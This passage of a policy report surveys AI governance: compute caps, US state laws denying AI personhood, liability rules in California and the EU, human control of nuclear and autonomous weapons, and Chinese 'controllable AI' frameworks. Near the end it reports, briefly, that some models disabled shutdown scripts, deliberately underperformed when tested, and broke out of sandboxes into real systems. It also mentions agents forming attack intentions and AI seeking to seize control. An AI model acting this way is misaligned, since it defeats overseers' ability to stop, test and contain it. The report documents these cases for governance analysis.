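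Aguirre's cap would forbid the planned training run, which would use five times the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. If the company started the run anyway, the metering in its chips should halt it on about day 58. Splitting the training into five stages would not avoid the cap, because it counts all the computation behind a model's output.

If the company instead found a more efficient method and trained an equally capable model with 9×10²⁶ FLOP, it would be under the cap. It would still need approval under Aguirre's licensing scheme if the model was also highly autonomous and general. The EU, California and New York would require the same documents as before.

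## Laws that deny AI legal personhood and place liability on people

Most legal systems already treat AI as an instrument. It can't own property, sign a contract or be sued, so anyone it harms has to hold a person or company responsible. Four American states have written this status into statute since 2022, and California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that their AI acted on its own. Some of the politicians behind these laws explicitly call AI a tool, but the laws put almost no limits on what people may build.

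### Four states where AI cannot be a person

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties, including companies and cities. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces the first laws against AI personhood to disputes about animals and nature. Tammy Nichols, who introduced Idaho's bill against AI personhood, warned legislators about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The governor signed the final version on 31 March 2022 (LegiScan, *ID H0720*, 2022), eight months before ChatGPT came out.

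The four laws differ in strength:

- **Idaho (2022).** AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" may not be granted personhood. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) preserves the status of corporations and other bodies that the state already recognised.
- **North Dakota (2023).** The original bill would have denied personhood even to corporations, as Liebman notes. The enacted version, North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, merely leaves AI out of the general definition of "person" in the state's laws.
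- **Utah (2024).** No government body, including the courts, may grant or recognise AI personhood. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists AI alongside weather, plants and astronomical objects.
- **Tennessee (2026).** "Person" in state law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites robot chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office.

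The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it died in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The bill would have made Oklahoma the fifth state with such a law. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told Kiowa County Press that AI is "a man-made tool" and should have no more rights than a hammer.

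Ohio's House Bill 469 was pending in June and will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it. The Regulatory Review also listed bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington as pending. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted four enacted laws in September, and none of these bills was among them.

According to AI Frontiers, the enacted laws have little immediate effect because AI had no legal rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from creating some. Supporters of tool-only AI would have a reason to support this, since an AI that could own property and make contracts might use those rights to accumulate wealth and power. But the laws don't settle whether an AI may run a corporation, which is itself a legal person. Someone could set up a company, let an agent make all its decisions and sign whatever the agent recommends. Ohio's bill would at least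 bar AI from holding corporate office.

Some scholars want the law to grant AI legal personhood. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting advanced AI systems own property could make them easier to hold accountable, because an AI with assets has something to lose. AI Frontiers finds this plausible enough to oppose permanent bans on AI personhood, but accepts that today's language models probably shouldn't be legal persons. It is still unclear whether the threat of a fine would influence an AI's behaviour.

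### Inventors, authors and "electronic persons"

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has tested AI's legal status in several court cases. He named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor in patent applications around the world. A US federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. Thaler also tried to register copyright in a picture, listing another AI, the "Creativity Machine", as its author. A second US appeals court rejected that claim in March 2025. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

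The judges in the copyright case observed that the Copyright Act treats machines as tools, not authors, wherever it discusses them, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit holds that human authorship is required*. In guidance from November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office likewise calls AI systems "instruments used by human inventors" and compares them to laboratory equipment.

These rulings allow an AI to invent things by itself, but they give companies a reason to keep people involved, because an invention or picture with no human creator gets no patent or copyright. The incentive is probably weak. Foley Hoag's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection* (2025) notes that the copyright ruling leaves open how much a person must contribute. The USPTO generally presumes that the people named on a patent application are the real inventors. A laboratory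 whose AI did all the thinking could name a researcher and might never be questioned about it, although a rival could later challenge the patent in court.

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to explore a long-term legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for repairing the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the Commission never proposed such a law. By October 2020 Parliament had reversed its position and wanted any reform to begin by clarifying that AI has no legal personality and exists to serve humanity. The idea still worries opponents of AI personhood. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) mentions it among signs that the law could move toward recognizing AI as a person.

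### Blaming the software

The 2017 resolution was an attempt to work out who is liable when a machine makes its own decisions. Many American lawmakers oppose AI personhood because of the same problem, fearing that companies would shift responsibility onto their software, as Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports.

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking a full-fare ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts the case and adds that no defendant had yet succeeded with such a defence.

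California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the person suing. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, they may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

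The person suing has to prove as much as before. An agent's autonomy can still help the defendant, because the more freely the agent chooses its own steps, the easier it is for its maker to argue that nobody could have foreseen the one that caused the damage.

AB 316 has a faint link to the people behind the tool-only idea. As background, the committee's analysis quotes a warning from the Asilomar Principles that AI's risks are "potentially catastrophic or existential". Those principles came from a 2017 conference that the Future of Life Institute organised. But the committee defends the bill on the ordinary grounds of negligence law, which compensates victims and encourages companies to take care. When the governor signed the bill, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) cited chatbots that had coaxed children into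 self-harm.

### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than AB 316 because it does not require proof of carelessness. Each member state must write the directive's rules into its own law by 9 December 2026, and they cover products that go on the market after that date.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Courts can presume some of these points if the technology makes proof excessively difficult or the company withholds evidence. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them.

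The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale when they decide whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. They cannot claim for property or data used only for work.

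In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover other kinds of harm. It would have helped victims who sued under national negligence rules. In some cases, a court could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

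### An agent loses $30,000

Suppose a retired teacher asks an AI financial agent to keep $50,000 of savings safe and earn some interest. One company trained the underlying model, and another built the agent. The agent mistakes a speculative cryptocurrency for a savings product, puts $40,000 into it and loses $30,000 by the next morning.

In California, AB 316 bars both companies from arguing in their defense that the agent acted by itself, but it does not remove the other obstacles to the teacher's claim. The teacher still has to show, for example, that the agent's builder was careless to let it buy unfamiliar assets without asking. The builder could reply that the teacher had given the agent very broad permissions, or that the model's developer was at fault. California courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract, so the teacher might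 have to rely on the terms of service, which the builder wrote.

A teacher in Portugal could not recover the lost savings under the Product Liability Directive, even if the agent was plainly defective, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. It would cover the cost of restoring personal files that the agent had deleted. The teacher would have to sue for the savings under Portuguese contract or negligence law. The withdrawn directive might have made the negligence claim easier to prove.

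Under Aguirre's proposal, liability depends on the kind of system the agent is. Aguirre gives trading bots as an example of strong autonomy, but a bot that can only trade is narrow, so its maker would face ordinary fault-based liability. If the agent were in the triple intersection, creating or operating it would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a category that American law already applies to activities such as using explosives. Both companies would be strictly liable, and the teacher could claim the whole $30,000 from either one without proving a mistake or a defect.

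The companies could avoid strict liability with a safety case, approved by an agency or an accredited auditor, showing that the expected harm was negligible. They could also avoid it by keeping the system's computation to no more than a tenth of Aguirre's caps. Labelling an agent "passive" would not exempt its developer if a modest modification could make the agent act alone.

### From legal status to design

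An AI system's legal status is a poor guide to its design. Utah bars its courts from recognising an AI as a person, yet its pilots let AI systems issue prescriptions with less and less review by doctors. The two policies are consistent because denying an AI legal rights doesn't limit what it may do or make it easier to control.

Liability could affect design more than legal status does, since a company that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to restrict it. The strength of that reason depends on the rule. AB 316 only prevents companies from using an agent's autonomy as a defense, and does not impose a stricter standard of liability on makers that give their agents more freedom. The EU directive is somewhat tougher, because unpredictable behaviour can count as a defect. Aguirre's rule would give makers the strongest reason to restrict their agents, because removing any one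 of the three properties would free them from strict liability.

There is little direct evidence from AI yet because these laws are so new, but studies of other industries support the idea that liability changes what companies build. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo examined medical implants in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, after the maker of faulty jaw implants went bankrupt, patients harmed by the implants began suing the large chemical company that had supplied a raw material for them. Suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers, and new patents for implants fell sharply compared with those for other medical devices.

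Similarly, if the developers of AI models had to pay for any harm other companies' agents caused, they might refuse to supply models for the riskiest agents. But liability could also discourage useful models, just as the lawsuits in the implant study discouraged useful implants along with dangerous ones. Aguirre's exemptions for weak, narrow and passive systems are meant to limit this problem, but they would work only if regulators could tell which systems deserved them.

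Liability is also weakest against the dangers that tool-only supporters fear most. A company that uses a very powerful system only for its own research has no customers who might sue. And once damages would bankrupt a company, the threat of larger damages adds little deterrence, even if a disaster would cost a hundred times what the company is worth. Aguirre's program therefore relies on licences and computing caps as well as liability.

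## Weapons and nuclear launch decisions reserved for humans

The United States, China, Britain and France have all publicly committed to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest case of governments reserving a decision for humans, and tool-only proposals would reserve far more decisions. The four countries' positions on conventional weapons are much looser. American policy allows a weapon to choose its own targets, and China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon describes a weapon that few armies would want. In November 2026, a treaty conference in Geneva could not agree to "negotiate" rules.

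### The nuclear commitments

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Asia Financial reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called the leaders' statement the first of its kind by the two countries.

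The Lima commitment is one sentence in a summary of a meeting and includes no way to check whether either side keeps it. It covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear command system also collects warnings from satellites and radar, assesses them, helps to plan a response and carries orders to the crews. AI could do all of this without breaking the commitment, as long as a person made the final decision.

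The United States, Britain and France have made a broader promise to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. France delivered the commitment at the UN on behalf of all three in its *Explanation of vote* (2025). The Trump administration joined this statement, so the American commitment outlasted Biden's presidency.

The word "informing" matters because a leader with minutes to respond has to rely on what the warning system reports. In 1983 a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer reading a confident assessment from an AI might find it harder to disagree, for the same reasons as the doctors and recruiters in the oversight experiments. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore school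 of international studies, adds that there is little data for training or testing such an AI. It might do well in simulations and still fail in a real crisis.

Congress put a version of the principle into law in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. Section 1638 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The section is a statement of policy and creates no offence or penalty. A stronger 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, which Congress did not pass, would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

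### Why the nuclear powers did not support the UN resolution

Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

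The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. According to the United Nations, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The governments that explained themselves gave different reasons:

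- **Russia** considered the resolution premature. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate argues that countries have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment would be open to varied interpretations. Russia wanted the nuclear-armed states to lead the discussion.
- **The United States, Britain and France** objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They repeated their own commitment to human control in the same statement.
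- **China** abstained for similar reasons, according to RSIS.
- **Pakistan** thought that the resolution left out nuclear risks from AI beyond command systems, and overlooked differences in how states run these systems and what they disclose.

Russia's objection about definitions is reasonable, because "human control" could mean an officer who independently checks the evidence for an attack, or one who has thirty seconds to confirm a machine's conclusion. The Western objection that the text omits the benefits of AI is less convincing, since the text calls for something all three governments have already promised. Australia also wanted more about the benefits but voted in favour. RSIS suspects that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

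The United States was blunter about a separate resolution on military AI in general. Its *Explanation of vote* rejects "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. The new one passed in committee by 166 votes to 5. It led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on the subject, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

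These votes therefore mostly show who the nuclear powers think should make the rules, and are poor evidence of whether a government would let AI launch a nuclear weapon.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

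The directive's requirement for "appropriate" human judgment does not mean that a human in the loop must approve each attack, though many people read it that way. For example, a commander might send a drone to search ten square kilometres for two hours and destroy any tank it recognises. Nobody approves the individual strikes, but the commander has chosen the area, the time limit and the type of target, and should have considered whether civilians or friendly tanks might be there. Under the directive, that could be enough human judgment. What counts as "appropriate" varies with the weapon, the mission and the surroundings.

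The directive's approval procedure is more demanding than this phrase. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces start using it. They consider, among other things, whether the weapon will stay within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, whether it will stop or get further input from its operator. Testing must show that it works as expected against an enemy who is trying to make it fail.

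Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. They include supervised systems that protect ships and bases from sudden attacks, such as guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

This procedure resembles Aguirre's licensing scheme more closely than anything in the EU AI Act, because officials can refuse permission before development starts and one of their main concerns is control. However, the Defense Department is both the regulator and the customer. The review also applies to weapons rather than AI models, so a highly capable general model that planned a whole military campaign would not need review if people or other systems did the firing.

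### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic, whose Claude models the department already used on classified networks, refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation.

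During the dispute, department officials objected to a supplier setting the limits on how they used AI, and wanted the law and their own policies to be the only restrictions. They did not argue that AI should kill without human involvement, and their spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no wish to use AI to develop weapons that would do so.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The company was therefore not asking for a permanent ban. Its position had the same form as a tool-only rule, but here a company proposed the rule and the government resisted it.

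OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department that same week. Under the wording OpenAI published, the department may not use the company's AI to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction may be weaker than it sounds, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but leaves open how much control a person must have over each attack. The department can also revise the directive, although OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. Those rules included the 2023 version of the directive, so the "any lawful use" policy had not replaced it.

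Meanwhile, the department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its fiscal year 2026 budget. Hegseth's January strategy also called for AI agents to help with tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

### China's five conditions

China has said that it favours banning some autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for the treaty talks in Geneva, it gave an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon five basic characteristics:

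- It is lethal.
- It carries out its whole task without human intervention or control.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon has to meet all five conditions. The tank-hunting drone fails at least two, because it attacks only tanks and does not teach itself new abilities. It would fail a third if its operator could call it back. A weapon that killed regardless of the target would already violate the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians. China could therefore support a ban with these conditions without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

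The list resembles Aguirre's triple intersection in that both apply only to systems that have several properties at once. Its last condition describes a kind of loss of control. But companies are competing to build the systems Aguirre wants to forbid, while hardly any general would want a weapon that nobody could stop or aim.

The same working paper accepts other autonomous weapons if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. This would bar an army from sending the tank-hunting drone beyond radio range, where no one could stop it. Chinese diplomats have sometimes gone further. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, called on countries to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence. Taken literally, that would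 rule out the drone. The working paper is probably a better guide to Chinese policy because its wording is much more exact.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Most countries want international rules on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on them every year since 2023, when 152 countries voted in favour. In 2024, 166 did, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Its draft called for work on the elements of an international instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* indicates similar support in autumn 2026.

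These resolutions are not binding, and the Assembly has left the detailed work to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

An expert group under the convention spent three years on a possible text. Its instructions were to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left for later whether the result would be binding. A draft from early 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to ThePrint. The draft combined the American term, "judgment", with "control", which normally suggests a more direct role for people. The group adopted its final report on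 4 September by consensus among 128 countries, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The convention's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with this work. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank over the final days:

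| Stage | What the delegates were considering |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 am | Negotiating an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions", that might not be binding |
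| Saturday, 3:30 am | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version. Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate", and Løvold blames the United States as well for weakening the text. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel as an opponent. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries will now try to develop rules by 2028. They have not settled whether those rules will be binding, and any of the opponents can still veto the result.

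Løvold concludes that countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Countries have already done this for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which they banned through separate negotiations in which no country had a veto. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could establish a clear rule and put some pressure on countries outside it, but it would not bind the largest military powers.

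### What reserving a decision achieves

In one respect, the nuclear commitments are stricter than a tool-only program. Utah's prescribing pilots and Aguirre's licences allow an AI more freedom if the evidence is good enough. The nuclear commitments have no such exception, so even an AI with a perfect record in exercises would not be allowed to decide on a launch.

These commitments reserve only one decision for humans, and the same AI could do almost any other job. Governments also had reasons for making them that do not depend on a fear of superintelligence. The nuclear resolution mainly addresses accidental or unauthorised war, which even a fairly simple AI could cause by mistaking a flock of birds for a missile. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly cite the protection of civilians and the laws of war.

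Some supporters of tool-only AI also want rules on autonomous weapons. Aguirre's Future of Life Institute has campaigned against these weapons for years, and Max Tegmark, speaking for the institute, called the Geneva outcome "an empty agreement". Their support does not show that the governments backing such rules want a tool-only program.

Reserving a decision for humans also does not guarantee that a person really makes it. Suppose a president's AI adviser had correctly assessed every crisis for ten years and now recommended a launch, with six minutes left to respond. The president would still have to give the order, which would satisfy the Lima commitment, but might be much like Aguirre's chief executive, who does little more than click "yes". The American, British and French promise to keep people involved in "informing" the decision comes closer to addressing this problem, but the three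 governments have not explained publicly how much of the analysis people must do themselves.

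## What Chinese officials mean by controllable AI

Chinese policy documents routinely call for AI to be "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控). Officials use the word in at least three senses. It can mean that people are able to direct and stop an AI system, that the state can manage AI's effects on politics and society, or that China does not depend on foreign technology. Only the first sense concerns the danger that tool-only programs address, so a call for controllable AI is not necessarily an endorsement of tool AI. So far, China has expressed the first sense mainly in speeches and guidelines.

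### One word, three senses

In its plainest sense, controllable AI means AI under human control. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, is China's basic statement on how the world should govern AI. It asks research organisations to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and also asks for AI that is more "controllable". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, gives the Chinese word as *kekongxing* (可控性), or controllability.

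The second sense is about politics and social order. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, asks developers to find alignment methods that "ensure risks like value and ethical risks are controllable". Here "controllable" describes the risks, and the framework's list of risks includes threats to "ideological security" and to the "traditional social order".

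A June 2026 guide to AI assistants applies both senses of "controllable". Xinhua wrote it with CAICT and others to help companies build agents that are "controllable, trustworthy and traceable". It requires a person to approve dangerous operations, which is human control in the ordinary sense, and it also requires an ideological security review for agents in government offices. Xinhua's report on the guide recommends the agency's own news archive as a source of reliable knowledge for aligning an assistant's values.

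The third sense usually appears in the phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable". Xi used it at a Politburo study session in April 2025, when he called for an independent and controllable base of AI hardware and software and a concentrated effort on advanced chips. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also expresses the worry behind the phrase, accusing "individual countries" of using export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools.

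A model that ran on Huawei chips and never criticised the Communist Party would be controllable in the second and third senses, even if nobody could shut it down. An American model that could always be shut down might not be controllable in either of those senses. Officials do not always distinguish between the senses. *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, summarises an essay on national security that calls for technologies to be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". The same passage accuses advanced countries of trying to stop latecomers from catching up.

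The third sense could even work against a tool-only program. With a complete chip industry of its own, China would be subject to Aguirre's computing caps only if its government put the necessary meters into Chinese chips.

### From the stop button to Xi's speech

China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, made one of the first prominent official statements about human control in July 2023, three months before the Initiative. Zhang told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotations are in MIRI's memo on Chinese statements. A stop button is a fairly modest demand because it assumes that the system is already running, and Zhang did not say which systems should never be built.

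The Initiative made human control one of many duties for research organisations, alongside making AI more explainable and data more accurate. It also called for risk-based testing and for an international institution under the United Nations to govern AI. But it insisted that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. A ban on the most powerful systems could be compatible with this if it applied to every country, but would not be if it preserved an American lead.

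In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum about "reckless competition among countries" in AI. He compared the danger to a grey rhino, a term for an obvious but ignored threat. That July, the foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Action Plan called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Safety governance is one of the plan's 13 points. Others cover innovation, digital infrastructure and the use of AI in industry.

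Xi said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI was advancing at "staggering speed", so governments had to keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control". He said they needed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control".

In 2023 the phrase described something that developers should do. Nearly three years later, in 2026, President Xi Jinping used it to describe a system of laws and monitoring that states should build. He still did not mention a limit on how capable AI may become.

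### Three versions of a safety framework

The most detailed official account of loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024.

The last risk listed in Version 1.0 was that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". The framework included little to prevent this, as its technical measures for the category dealt with discrimination and with emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government and infrastructure.

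Two other passages in version 1.0 are closer to tool-only thinking. Under one, companies should remove features that people might abuse and keep AI systems from offering services "beyond the preset scope". The other proposes registering any system whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, and requiring its developer to protect it from design through use. This resembles the registration in Aguirre's scheme, but the framework gives no figure for the threshold and does not propose letting officials refuse registration.

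Version 2.0 took the danger more seriously, warning that AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence and then seek power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the practical measures: people should keep the final say at critical stages, and systems should have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

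Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. In its preface, TC260 warns that AI is already showing a self-accelerating trend, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed their foresight and control. Aguirre also expects a loss of control to happen this way, but TC260 draws a milder conclusion and asks for "attention and vigilance".

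The principle on loss of control now repeats Xi's July speech almost word for word, including the system of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response. The new version adds that the most pressing risks include agents whose behaviour gets out of control.

It also cites reported cases to support the warning. Some models that were told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Some broke out of an isolated environment to improve their test scores and intruded into real systems outside. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the "operational controllability" and "interruptibility" of AI. This is the sense of *kekong* that a tool-only supporter would want.

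Yet the same document describes AI as a "technological tool" for developing the economy, in the same sentence that warns AI might escape human control. The document uses the word "tool" to introduce the risk that people will misuse AI, not to set a requirement for AI systems.

### How the framework grades risk

Version 2.0 introduced a method for grading AI by risk, and version 3.0 keeps it. The grade depends on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Regulators should match their measures to the grade.

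The method makes sense for ordinary products. A hospital's diagnostic system needs stricter treatment than a game, and a fault does more damage in an assistant with 100 million users than in one with a thousand. But the method may work badly for the systems Aguirre fears. An extremely capable AI that only does AI research and has 50 users would score high on intelligence and low on scale, and its field might not count as sensitive. Unless a high intelligence score is enough for a high grade, this system could be graded lower than a mediocre medical chatbot.

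The agent appendix is the longest in version 3.0, at nine pages in the Chinese text compared with three for the appendix on grading. According to the main text, an agent can have more permissions than it needs or misread what its user wants, and attackers can tamper with its tools or corrupt its memory. Most of these risks are familiar from ordinary software security, but a later passage warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task might, on its own, form the intention to attack another system and carry out the attack.

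### Who wrote it and who must obey it

TC260 drafted version 3.0 under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Two of the regulator's research bodies took part, along with other institutes and companies. Sheehan and Singer note that the contributors to version 2.0 included Alibaba and Huawei. The text therefore reflects the views of a fairly broad group of Chinese experts, and the regulator evidently approves of it, but it does not commit the Politburo or the legislature to anything.

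The framework is voluntary. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, calls it a benchmark and expects that regulators may use it when they supervise AI products. In the Chinese version of the interview, reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer mentions new "red lines" for downloading and using open-source models. The term is loose here, because the framework has no penalties.

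Some of the framework's contents may become binding later. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and those on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. That standard was evidently unfinished in April 2026, since Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 still listed risk grading, along with agent safety, among its priorities for the year.

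Testing also lags. An official from one of the regulator's technical centres said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional tests to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. A grading scheme depends on such tests to measure how intelligent or how well protected an AI system is.

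The government has been less hesitant about the second sense of "controllable". Its binding 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". Companies must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Sheehan and Singer think the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far is control over politically sensitive content.

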